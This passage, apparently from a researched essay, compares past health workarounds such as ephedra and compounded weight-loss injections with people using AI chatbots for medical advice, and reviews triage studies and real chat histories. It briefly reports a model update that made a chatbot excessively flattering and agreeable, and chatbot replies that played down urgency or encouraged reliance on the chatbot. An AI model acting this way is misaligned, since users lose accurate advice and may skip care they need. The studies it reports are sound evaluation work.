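4. If the FDA wants a product off the market, the agency has to prove that it presents a significant or unreasonable risk.

Companies had no duty to tell the FDA about injuries, so the agency had to prove harm without access to the best records of it.

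Ephedra, a Chinese herb also called ma huang, contains ephedrine and related stimulants that speed up the heart and narrow blood vessels. Companies sold it for weight loss and athletic performance, often combined with caffeine. In 1997, after hundreds of reports of injury, the FDA proposed to cap the dose and ban the combination with caffeine. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, concluded in 1999 that the agency was right to be concerned but had based its proposed dose limits on only 13 reports. The FDA withdrew most of the proposal in 2000.

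Metabolife International, which made the best-selling ephedra product, had far more information. In 1998 it told the FDA that no consumer had ever notified it of a serious health problem caused by the product. In 2002, facing lawsuits and a federal criminal investigation, it handed over its records of customers' calls. In *Review of Health-Related Call Records for Users of Metabolife 356*, published in 2003, the auditors counted 14,684 calls about health problems, including reports of 18 heart attacks, 26 strokes, 43 seizures and 5 deaths.

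Many of these records were brief notes by call-centre staff, so they cannot show that ephedra caused any particular stroke. But with them, the FDA could have followed up with the callers while they were still reachable. No law required companies to report complaints to the agency, but lying about them was illegal, and one of the company's founders later went to prison for it.

Makers of ephedra supplements blamed injuries on customers who took too much. But a 2003 RAND review of clinical trials found that people given ephedra or ephedrine had two to three times the odds of side effects, including palpitations and psychiatric symptoms, compared with people given a placebo. Trial participants take set doses, so this is evidence that the product itself was harmful. The benefit was about 0.9 kg of extra weight loss a month, and no trial had tested whether it lasted.

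In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher, died of heatstroke after taking an ephedra product, and a medical examiner said the product had contributed. The FDA's ban on ephedra took effect in April 2004, ten years after Congress passed the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act. By then, reports had linked ephedra to about 155 deaths. In 2005 a manufacturer persuaded a federal judge in Utah that the FDA had not proved harm at low doses, but an appeals court restored the full ban in 2006. Later that year, Congress required supplement companies to report serious injuries to the FDA.

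### Grey-market and compounded injections

Semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (Mounjaro and Zepbound) are weekly injections that imitate gut hormones and reduce appetite. Demand exceeded supply, and the FDA put Wegovy on its shortage list in March 2022 and tirzepatide that December. During a shortage, US pharmacies may make their own versions from bulk ingredients, a practice called compounding. *FDA logs more than 1,700 adverse event reports involving compounded semaglutide* (Buntz, 2026) describes the online industry that followed. Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide and loses sales to the copies, estimated in January 2026 that as many as 1.5 million Americans were still using compounded versions of these drugs.

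The FDA does not review compounded drugs before sale, but a licensed prescriber and a pharmacist should be responsible for each one. Grey-market vials usually have neither safeguard. Sellers label them "for research use only" but often include dosing instructions.

Compounded weight-loss drugs are the clearest example of injury by misuse. Most approved versions come in pens that deliver a measured dose. Compounded versions often come in a vial, and the patient draws up the drug with an insulin syringe, on which 100 units equals one millilitre. Suppose the vial contains 5 mg of semaglutide per millilitre and the patient needs the usual starting dose of 0.25 mg. She should draw 0.05 ml, or 5 units. If she draws 50 units, she injects 2.5 mg, ten times too much. The drug stays in the body for weeks, so she cannot undo the mistake. Another pharmacy may sell a different strength, which changes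 the correct number of units.

Buntz reports tenfold errors of this kind. The FDA has received reports of dosing errors that put some patients in hospital, and health professionals had miscalculated some of the doses. Adverse event reports to the agency for compounded semaglutide rose from over 455 at the end of February 2025 to 990 by 31 May 2026. Reports for compounded tirzepatide rose from more than 320 to more than 730 over the same period. The February 2025 totals come from Tampa Free Press' *FDA Warns Against Unapproved, Compounded GLP-1 Weight Loss Drugs*.

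The totals more than doubled in 15 months, but they do not show that compounded drugs are more dangerous than approved ones. Many of the reported symptoms also occur with the approved versions, and the FDA often cannot tell whether the drug caused them. According to Buntz, most of the 22,966 cases that poison centres handled for this class of drug from 2019 to 2025 involved accidental errors with approved products. However, the FDA thinks its totals are too low because federal law does not require most compounding pharmacies to report injuries.

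The companies may also have kept some complaints to themselves, as Metabolife did. In 2025 California's pharmacy board sought to revoke the licence of Empower Pharmacy, a large Houston compounder, alleging that it had suppressed safety data. *Safety risks in the GLP-1 market* (2026), from the advocacy group Partnership for Safe Medicines, also describes a facility that concealed a patient's hospitalisation.

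Bad products add to the harm. The FDA (2026) describes serious problems with sterile production at the compounder ProRx, which had recalled vials of both drugs because it could not assure that they were sterile. BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s* reports that three people were told to go to the emergency room after taking products from another compounder, GenoGenix.

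The grey market appears to be worse. *HHS gave 6 peptides permission without proof* (Gounder, 2026) describes a $90 vial from a Brooklyn corner shop, labelled as the experimental weight-loss drug retatrutide. University of Iowa scientists found filler and 13 bacterial colonies in it, but no drug. More than a third of about 6,400 samples that buyers and sellers had sent to a laboratory had doses at least 10% above or below the label. People chose which samples to send, so the true share could be higher or lower.

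### The law on injections in late 2026

Tirzepatide's shortage ended in December 2024 and semaglutide's in February 2025. The FDA's last grace period for copies ended on 22 May 2025. Since then the rules have depended on who makes the drug.

Outsourcing facilities make compounded drugs in bulk. FDA inspects them, and they must report injuries. According to National Law Review, they can no longer copy either drug from bulk ingredients, because neither is on the shortage list or on a separate list of ingredients for which there is a clinical need. In May 2026, FDA proposed keeping both off that second list (*List of Bulk Drug Substances for Which There Is a Clinical Need*, 2026). It saw no reason to think that the approved drugs were medically unsuitable for some patients, and it does not count a lower price as a clinical need.

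Ordinary pharmacies, which fill individual prescriptions, may not regularly make what is "essentially a copy" of a drug on the market unless the prescriber decides that a change makes a significant difference for that patient. Some pharmacies added vitamins and relied on that exception. CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reports that the FDA warned Empower on 18 September 2026, accusing it of making copies in "inordinate amounts". *美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視* (康, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the letter, reports that the agency did not accept added vitamins as a significant difference in themselves and found the same justification repeated across large numbers of prescriptions. The letter is not a court ruling, and a bill to cap copies at 20 a month per pharmacy was still in committee in August.

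The government has moved in the opposite direction on other peptides, which are short chains of amino acids such as semaglutide. Wellness sellers promote several unapproved ones for healing injuries, building muscle or slowing ageing. On 28 October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, announced that it did not intend to act against pharmacies that compound six of them: BPC-157, epitalon, KPV, MOTS-c, semax and TB-500. *FDA grants enforcement discretion to compounding six peptides* (2026), from the pharmacists' association NCPA, notes that the government gave no end date.

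RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two more peptides, rejects one for compounding list* reports that in July an FDA advisory committee backed six of the seven peptides before it. FDA reviewers had recommended against all six. The vote on BPC-157 was 8 to 6, weeks after the agency had appointed eight new members, six of whom had ties to the wellness industry. Gounder reports that the reviewers counted about 80 people who had received BPC-157 in human studies. If a side effect affects one user in 100, there is a 45% chance that none of 80 people will have it.

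*FDA scientists opposed the Trump administration's move to ease peptides access* (Perrone, 2026) reports that HHS first wanted a formal rule listing the peptides as suitable for compounding. FDA officials warned that their scientists would not support one, so HHS instead chose not to enforce the existing rules. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argues that Americans are already turning to grey-market peptides from China and elsewhere, according to *Trump administration advances plan for peptide drugs favored by RFK Jr* (Perrone, 2026), published earlier that month.

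Gounder, a doctor, agrees that a licensed pharmacy is better than a corner shop. However, she objects that the policy requires a test of the raw powder but not of the finished vial, and sets no deadline for reporting serious side effects. In 2012, a Massachusetts compounding pharmacy sold contaminated steroid injections that infected 753 people and killed 64.

The policy has not yet brought these six peptides to the largest online sellers. Noom and Hims & Hers both launched peptide lines in November, but neither sells any of the six, according to Rennie's *Is BPC-157 Legal Now?* (2026). The FDA has also listed safety concerns about GHRP-2 and ipamorelin, two compounded peptides outside the policy. 2 Minute Medicine summarises these warnings in *FDA identifies safety concerns for compounded peptide injections* (2026).

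### How long it took to recognise the harm

| Case | Main route to injury | Other route | Time to recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laetrile | Replacement | Bad product (cyanide) | About 30 years, from the 1950s to the 1982 trial |
| Ephedra | Bad product | Misuse | About 3 years from the 1994 act to the FDA's first proposed limits, and 10 to the ban |
| Compounded weight-loss drugs | Misuse | Bad product | About 2 years, from the first shortage listing to an FDA alert on dosing errors in July 2024 |
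| Unapproved wellness peptides | Unknown | Bad product in some grey-market vials | Too little human data to tell |

Much of the difference comes from how easily a victim or doctor can connect the injury with the product. Someone who injects ten times too much semaglutide may start vomiting within a day and will probably suspect the injection. The contaminated steroids caused a rare fungal meningitis, so a single case alarmed a doctor in Tennessee, who reported it on 18 September 2012. The pharmacy began recalling the drug eight days later.

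Heart attacks and strokes are common, so a doctor treating one in the 1990s had little reason to ask about diet pills. Metabolife could more easily have seen a pattern because thousands of customers had called the company.

The harm from replacing standard treatment is the hardest to detect, because the patient dies of the disease she already had. Her death certificate lists cancer, and nobody reports a skipped operation to the FDA. Johnson and his colleagues published their estimate of this harm 36 years after the laetrile trial, and they needed a national registry to find 281 patients who had forgone standard treatment.

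## What the past cases predict about AI

Six conditions seem to account for most of the difference between the workarounds that helped their users and those that injured them.

### Six conditions that made workarounds safer

1. Users know the product's quality. FixHepC arranged tests of its drugs, whereas the buyer of a grey-market vial has only the label.
2. Users can see that it is failing in time to act. A glucose monitor shows trouble within minutes, but a cancer patient on laetrile could not feel whether her tumour was growing.
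3. It reaches people who had no effective care, and does not replace care that works. Hepatitis C importers had no treatment to give up, whereas many cancer patients who chose alternative medicine did.
4. Backup is close, as a hospital was for most Aid Access users.
5. The seller does not profit from continued use. OpenAPS gives its design away, whereas Metabolife earned more the longer people took its pills.
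6. Users are unusually skilled, or the product asks little of them. Many people who build insulin systems have scientific or medical training, whereas anyone with a vial of compounded semaglutide may have to measure her own dose.

The safer workarounds met most of these conditions at once, so a handful of cases cannot show how much each condition matters. Replacement probably matters most, because it has the largest measured effect, and skill probably matters least, because Aid Access worked for ordinary users. The conditions were also drawn from these cases, so testing them requires a new case, such as AI.

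### Three uses of AI

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. It found that 20% used chatbots to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. In KFF's spring poll, which asked about the past year, the shares were 19% and 16%. Neither poll asked specifically about using chatbots in emergencies or for months of therapy.

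| Condition | Explaining a laboratory result | Deciding whether to go to an emergency department | Months of therapy for depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known quality | Partly: a laboratory answers for the number, but nobody checks the explanation | No | No, and the model may change between sessions |
| Visible failure | Usually, at the next appointment | Within hours or days, sometimes too late | Rarely, because mood varies anyway |
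| Reaches people without care | Mostly adds to existing care | Depends on what the user would have done otherwise | For some users; others forgo a therapist |
| Backup | The doctor who ordered the test | A hospital, if the user goes | Often none |
| No profit from continued use | Mostly met: one question earns little | Mostly met | Not met: subscriptions and advertising reward long use |
| Skilled users | No, but a doctor can correct mistakes | No, and users must know which symptoms to mention | No, and depression can distort judgement |
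| Predicted result | Mostly safe | Many helped, a few gravely injured | Early relief, with risk that grows over time |

The quality of a chatbot's advice is hard to know partly because the answer depends on what the user types. In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) put parents' questions about high blood glucose to six AI systems. All six sometimes advised a dose of insulin without clearly warning the parent to allow for insulin still working from an earlier dose, which risks an overdose. The failure rate changed with the details supplied about meals, past doses and treatment. A home-built insulin system automatically allows for insulin from earlier doses every few minutes.

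Users are also poorly placed to notice such mistakes. In Pew's survey, only 5% of people who used chatbots for health called the information unhelpful, but people may also find a wrong answer helpful if they cannot tell it is wrong. KFF's June poll found that most users were confident they could tell true health information from false, and that few checked it with a doctor or another source. Chatbot users, like Loop users, are better educated than average, but a degree does not teach people which symptoms matter. Pew found that 44% of college graduates used chatbots for health, compared with 23% of adults with no more than a high school education.

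Explaining a laboratory result should be the safest of the three uses, because a doctor has usually ordered the test and will discuss it. Among people who had used AI for health, 28% told KFF that a major reason for using it was getting test results before they could talk to a provider. The prediction is that this use will rarely injure anyone whose doctor does follow up, and that the people injured will be those who skip follow-up because the explanation reassured them. The prediction is wrong if patients with abnormal results who consult a chatbot skip follow-up much more often than similar patients who do not, even when they have a doctor.

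Unlike a pill, a chatbot can send its user to hospital, but in an emergency a single wrong reassurance can keep her away. The prediction is that most serious injuries will come from under-triage, meaning advice to seek less urgent care than the user needs. Chatbots are also predicted to do worse with real users than on complete case descriptions written by researchers, because frightened people leave things out. This second prediction fails if ordinary users with a chatbot choose the right level of care as often as the chatbot does alone. One randomised study of 1,298 people, which the journal JUCM summarises, already points towards the prediction.

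Chatbot therapy for depression meets almost none of the conditions, though it does reach some people who have no therapist. If the past cases are a guide, those people will feel better in the first weeks, but harm will grow over months of use, mostly among people with more severe illness who put off treatment that would have worked. This prediction would be wrong if a study lasting at least six months found that people with moderate or severe depression who rely on a chatbot recover as often, and start treatment as often, as similar people who do not.

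For *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (2026), Cooper, Guridi and colleagues interviewed 24 specialists in technology, ethics, policy and clinical care. When a tool promised only general wellbeing, the specialists worried less about whether it worked than about whether it displaced clinical care, friendships and other self-care. Several pointed out that a company loses money when it turns away users who are unsuited to its tool or use it too much.

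### Two predictions about policy

When a state bans apps sold as therapy, most of their users will probably move to general-purpose chatbots rather than human therapists. Patients took laetrile in Mexico when American courts and regulators restricted it, and requests to Aid Access were highest in states that banned telemedicine for abortion. Such laws apply to sellers, and Wexler notes that the FDA regulates the sale of medical products, not what people do to their own bodies at home.

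Recent state laws in the US offer a rough test of this prediction. Five states restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2026, joining Illinois and Nevada, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*. Newsday reports that many of the earlier laws do not cover products like ChatGPT. The prediction fails if total use of AI for mental health falls in those states compared with similar states, or if visits to therapists rise by about as much as app use falls.

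A simple count before and after a ban would mislead, because cautious apps are losing to general-purpose chatbots even without bans. Woebot, a therapy chatbot that once operated in more than 120 countries, closed while seeking FDA approval, partly because of competition from LLM products that did not seek it (Cooper et al.). The founder of Yara AI, a small therapy app, shut it down over safety concerns, and Fortune (2025) reports that many of its potential users were relying on ChatGPT and similar products.

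Harm will be noticed late, especially when it looks like ordinary illness. Sudden or strange injuries should surface first, as they did with contaminated steroids, and some already have. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* (2026) mentions poison centres and emergency departments that have seen patients who acted on chatbot advice about drug interactions. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes patients in UK clinics whose emerging psychosis or mania seemed to involve chatbots.

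Forgone care is much harder to notice, and chatbot users are unlikely to collect the evidence themselves. Wexler gives several reasons why only the diabetes movement produced much research. Patients focus on getting better, and those who succeed have little reason to start gathering data. Doses and methods vary so much that results are hard to pool, and doctors stay away for fear of liability. Chatbot conversations vary even more than home-made treatments, and chatbot users have no organisation like OpenAPS. When doctors writing in Psychiatric Times (2025) looked for chatbot harms, they had to rely on academic databases, news reports and technology journalism because nobody was monitoring the harms systematically. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register of chatbot harms, like the registers for drug harms.

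The prediction will be wrong if routine monitoring by makers or regulators produces a sound estimate of deaths or missed treatment before lawsuits or outside researchers do.

### Where chatbots differ from past workarounds

Chatbots don't run out, and they are easier to get than the treatments in some of the past cases. Importing hepatitis C drugs took money and a willing doctor, and Wexler notes that home-built magnetic brain stimulators never caught on, probably because they are hard to make. Anyone with a phone can open ChatGPT, including people who already have a doctor. KFF's spring poll found that far more people turn to chatbots for convenience than because of cost or the lack of a provider. This weakens the hopeful part of the therapy prediction, which relies on reaching people who have no other care.

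People who lose access to one AI product are more likely to move to another because alternatives are plentiful and switching costs nothing, but this weakens the assumption that they will end up with something more dangerous. A patient who loses access to compounded semaglutide may buy a contaminated vial, whereas a person who loses a therapy app gets a mainstream product, which may be better or worse than the app.

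Most people who use AI for health care do not think they are evading regulation. Loop users knew that no regulator had approved their system, and some Aid Access users risked prosecution, so both groups had reason to read the instructions carefully. Someone who asks a chatbot about a cholesterol result may think of it as a web search and so take less care. If caution protected the earlier users, even the prediction about laboratory results is too optimistic.

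The displacement prediction also becomes less certain, because a casual user may stop when an app disappears. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, borrow from drug policy and warn that prohibition could drive use underground. That warning fits chatbots poorly, since a person who moves from a banned app to ChatGPT has done nothing illegal and can tell her doctor. It is more relevant to people who ask about illicit drugs. According to the Petrie-Flom Center article, harm reduction organisations see them turning to AI for information they feel too stigmatised to seek from clinicians.

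The maker can also change a chatbot for everyone overnight. In 1937, after a poisonous medicine reached American pharmacies, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). An AI company can correct a dangerous answer without having to locate its users. Such changes most weaken the emergency prediction, which could be right about one model and wrong about its successor, so any test has to record the model and the date. Updates can also cause harm just as quickly. Moëll and Sand Aronsson note that users of a chat window cannot easily tell which version they have, and that one update had recently made a model excessively prone to flatter and agree with users.

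The prediction that harms will be noticed late is weaker for AI, mainly because an AI company can store whole conversations and search millions of them. Metabolife heard only from customers who phoned. Cooper and colleagues cite a figure of more than a million people a week talking to ChatGPT about suicide, and no supplement company could have made a similar count. But a conversation usually stops before the outcome. The company may see that its chatbot told a man to rest without learning that he died that night. It also has the same reasons as Metabolife to withhold bad news. AI companies may therefore notice some harms early while the public still learns of them late.

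### Other historical comparisons

Most writers who compare AI with medical history cite drug disasters. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* starts with Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that killed more than 100 people in 1937. The AI Now Institute notes that Congress passed the 1938 drug law after those deaths and strengthened it in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. *Certified Safe* compares AI regulation to drug regulation in the 1930s, when firms largely policed themselves, and argues that the most advanced AI models should need approval.

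Thalidomide is a better match for therapy chatbots than the elixir, which killed quickly enough for doctors to trace the harm. Szczesny, in *Thalidomide and Mental Health AI Tools*, stresses that thalidomide worked for morning sickness and that its harm appeared only after wide distribution. The comparison is limited because a drug is the same in every packet, while conversations vary. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about supplements and over-the-counter drugs, the comparisons their specialists favoured. The comparisons also included two service providers: yoga instructors, who promise no result, and primary care doctors, who must refer patients they cannot help.

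*Emerging shadow health systems* comes closer to the workaround comparison. It argues from a European perspective that health chatbots are becoming an alternative first point of contact and can sometimes substitute for regular care.

The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) rejects the medical comparison for wellness apps, arguing that they are not medical devices by any reasonable definition and that the FDA would be wrong to regulate them as such. This is an argument about legal categories, which the six conditions do not depend on; ephedra, for example, injured people even though it was legally a supplement.

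Rowe's *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied* raises a stronger objection. He puts the diagnostic error rate in primary care at 10–15% and argues that nobody warns patients against seeing doctors because of it. For a patient on a six-month waiting list, he says, AI should be compared with no care at all. He likens warnings about AI to abstinence messaging, which he thinks fails because the behaviour is already happening.

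By Rowe's own figures, though, only one in four of the people in the UK who use chatbots instead of seeing a GP do so because of NHS waiting times. Many of the others may well have seen a doctor otherwise. He also cites a finding that one in five people who used AI for health advice decided against seeing a professional because of what the chatbot told them. He takes this as a reason to improve the advice, but some of these people may have gone without care they needed, and the figure does not show how many.

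## Chatbot advice on physical illness: where it fails and how often

Whether a chatbot is better than no care depends on how often its advice is wrong and how people act on it. A consultation has five stages: the user describes a problem, the model may ask for more detail, the model answers, the user interprets the answer, and the user acts. An error at any stage can injure someone, but most tests of medical AI cover only the answer.

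### A poisoning, stage by stage

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of a 60-year-old man who had read about the harm done by table salt, which is sodium chloride. He asked ChatGPT how to eliminate chloride from his diet, then replaced his salt with sodium bromide, a similar-looking compound that is toxic when it builds up in the body. He ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors treated him for days before he was lucid enough to mention the swap.

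His question contained a mistake, because health advice about salt mostly concerns the sodium. A doctor would probably have asked why he wanted to avoid chloride. The doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so nobody knows whether ChatGPT asked, or whether it recommended eating bromide, mentioned it as a substitute for some industrial use, or warned against eating it. The man took the answer to mean that bromide was safe to eat, and he apparently did not check with anyone who knew better.

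The case shows that a chatbot can contribute to a poisoning, but how much its answer was to blame is unknown. Anyone who sued over such an injury would face the same uncertainty.

### What the user says and what the model asks

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran the best experiment on the human side of a consultation, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. From August to October 2024, they gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios about someone who falls ill at home. The ten scenarios had causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to choose the right service, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions that led to their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

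The study randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. All three models are now old.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right service 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right service about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

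This supports the prediction that chatbots do worse with real users than on complete case descriptions, at least for models from 2024. The gap between model and user in choosing a service was clear for GPT-4o and Command R+ but not statistically significant for Llama 3.

Part of the problem was what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user supplied more symptoms later. Some users asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, which narrowed the answers they got. Real first messages may be worse, because a sick person has to notice the relevant facts, whereas these participants had them all in writing.

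*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, ask questions when a patient's story is incomplete, as a good doctor does. The researchers rebuilt 500 cases from medical dialogues and patients' messages, and revealed each patient's story in up to three steps. At each step, the right response was to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a routine appointment, or recommend urgent care. The researchers scored the models on 269 steps held back for the final test.

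When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a routine appointment before they had enough information to choose the right level of care.

Two features of the test may make the models look worse than they are. Hua and colleagues limited answers to about 225 words, which may have affected 9% of them, including some that would have ended with a question. They also had GPT-5.5 sort each answer into one of the four categories, although many answers mix several. When a user wrote only that she felt dizzy, ChatGPT told her to sit or lie down, listed the symptoms that need an ambulance, and then asked four questions. Hua and colleagues object that a dizzy person would struggle to find the next step in such a long answer, but another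 doctor might call it prudent.

### What the model answers

Most of the public argument about chatbot triage concerns one study. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios across 21 clinical areas. Each had a version with symptoms only and one that added findings such as blood results, making 60 vignettes (short case descriptions). The researchers also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as lack of insurance, and whether a relative or friend played the symptoms down. In each of the 960 answers they collected, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

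ChatGPT Health did best on cases of intermediate urgency. Where only one urgency level was correct, it was right 93% of the time for patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 77% of the time for those who should go within 24 to 48 hours. For patients who could stay at home, it recommended seeing a doctor in 83 of 128 answers (65%), but never recommended an emergency department. For emergencies, it recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 answers (52%).

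The emergency figure comes from only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health's answer described raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a separate test of strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, it missed none in 128 answers. ChatGPT Health therefore seems to recognise textbook emergencies but do worse when the danger depends on how an illness is likely to progress.

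Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object that the test did not resemble ordinary use. Its prompt required a one-letter answer, forbade clarifying questions and told the model to use only the information in the message. They tested six commercial models available in 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the same vignettes, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

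With the original prompt, these models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in 17% of their answers. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose. It fell to 21% when they kept the patient's words but again required the models to answer with a letter.

The 50% figure is less alarming than it looks, because every prose answer counted as a miss had told the patient to see someone the same day, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. The typical answer to the diabetic patient without test results was to check his glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them. A doctor who audited two prose answers from these vignettes judged both safe. Of all the prose answers, 60% depended on something the patient still had to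 check or report, which a test with one message and one reply cannot score.

This is a good reason not to read 52% as the share of emergencies that ChatGPT misses. It does not settle the asthma case, because the six models rarely sent the asthma patient without test results to an emergency department, whatever the format. The auditing doctor doubted that the patient needed to go immediately, while Ramaswamy and colleagues think no experienced clinician would delay. The design also cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in scoring, because each format produced new answers.

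Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested chatbots in conditions closer to ordinary use. In July 2026 they typed 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, a third of them describing emergencies, into the public websites of ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. Two respiratory doctors judged the answers against standards fixed in advance, without knowing which model had written each one. They rated 88% of ChatGPT's answers clinically acceptable, 81% of Gemini's and 74% of Grok's.

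Xiao and colleagues also asked every question a second time in a new conversation. The two answers were clinically consistent for 94% of questions with ChatGPT, 89% with Gemini and 85% with Grok. A user who asks only once cannot know whether a second attempt would have changed the advice.

| Test | Models | Emergencies or urgent cases under-triaged | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 52% | 64 answers on 4 vignettes |
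| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six models offered in 2026 | 17%, 21% or 50%, depending on format | The same 4 vignettes |
| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 | 8%, 16% and 22% | 50 questions per model |
| Hua and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | 16% and 20% without the short instruction; 10% and 14% with it | 51 steps per model |

These figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the tests set different thresholds for urgency. Hua and colleagues count same-day care as urgent, for example, while Ramaswamy and colleagues accept only the emergency department. My best reading of the newer tests is that chatbots miss between about one in twelve and one in five well-described emergencies.

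### What happens in real conversations

Vignettes leave out real chatbot users. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories, dating from December 2022 to February 2026. The histories included 15,555 conversations about health. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, and each conversation took the score of its lowest-scoring reply. A score of 3 or below counted as high-risk.

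Most conversations scored well, and the median score was 6. The high-risk share was 21% in Nigeria, 22% in India and Brazil, and 26% in Pakistan. That share was 8% to 12% for general health information but 33% to 48% for questions about a person's symptoms, test results, medicines or existing conditions.

One of the researchers then read 128 high-risk conversations and sorted the failures into five kinds. A conversation could show more than one.

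- Wrong or harmful advice (48%), such as advising against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease.
- No referral to a professional, or playing down the urgency (44%). One reply listed only harmless causes for chest pain during exertion.
- Harmful treatment (25%), such as giving a pregnant user specific drug doses without suggesting that she consult anyone.
- Diagnosis without safeguards (25%). A user with severe anaemia got advice on diet and exercise.
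- Encouraging unhealthy behaviour or reliance on the chatbot (25%), mostly in conversations about emotions.

The anaemia case casts some doubt on the prediction that explaining laboratory results will be mostly safe, because the prediction depends on a doctor following up, and some of these users may not have had one.

The scores are a model's estimates of risk. Nobody checked what happened to the users, and no panel of clinicians rated the replies. The participants were online workers who agreed to share their chats for money, so the percentages do not represent whole countries.

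Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then gave the judge a profile of what each user had revealed in earlier conversations. In the 5,657 conversations where they could do this, the high-risk share rose from 29% to 45%. For example, advice to lift heavy weights looked harmless until the profile showed that the user had had surgery on the small intestine. Some of the rise may come from the scoring rules, which allowed the judge to mark down replies to vulnerable users. But the judge's separate ratings of how likely and how severe the harm would be also rose, on scales that had not changed.

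The high-risk share rose from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, in India from 11% to 29%. It was lower for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1, with the sharpest drop in Nigeria, from 30% to 10%, but it stayed above the GPT-3.5 level in every country, and GPT-5.2 served few of the conversations. This doesn't prove that the newer models gave worse advice. They served later conversations, which may have involved harder questions, and a longer conversation has more chances to contain one bad reply. Still, the result is some reason to doubt that better benchmark scores make ordinary use safer.

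### Links to clinics that sell treatments

A chatbot's answer can also go wrong because of its sources. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes research led by health sciences professor Jeremy Snyder. His team ran 540 queries on six chatbots from five cities, asking common questions about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, such as whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's. Stem cell treatment remains unproven for all three conditions. The team collected 5,025 links from the answers.

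Businesses selling treatments to consumers accounted for 23.4% of the links. Their share was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. Although Grok had the lowest share, it did worst of the three models on lung questions, so doing well on one kind of safety test does not guarantee doing well on another.

A clinic can appear in a chatbot's answer without paying the chatbot's maker, but it needs a web page that the chatbot's search will find. About 17% of the commercial links led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, an autism therapy that nobody had asked about. Snyder's team believes those clinics published pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches.

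The team counted links rather than bad recommendations, and it did not track whether anyone went to a clinic. The harm it points to is people replacing effective treatment with alternatives such as laetrile. Snyder notes that less scrupulous companies often target illnesses that affect children.

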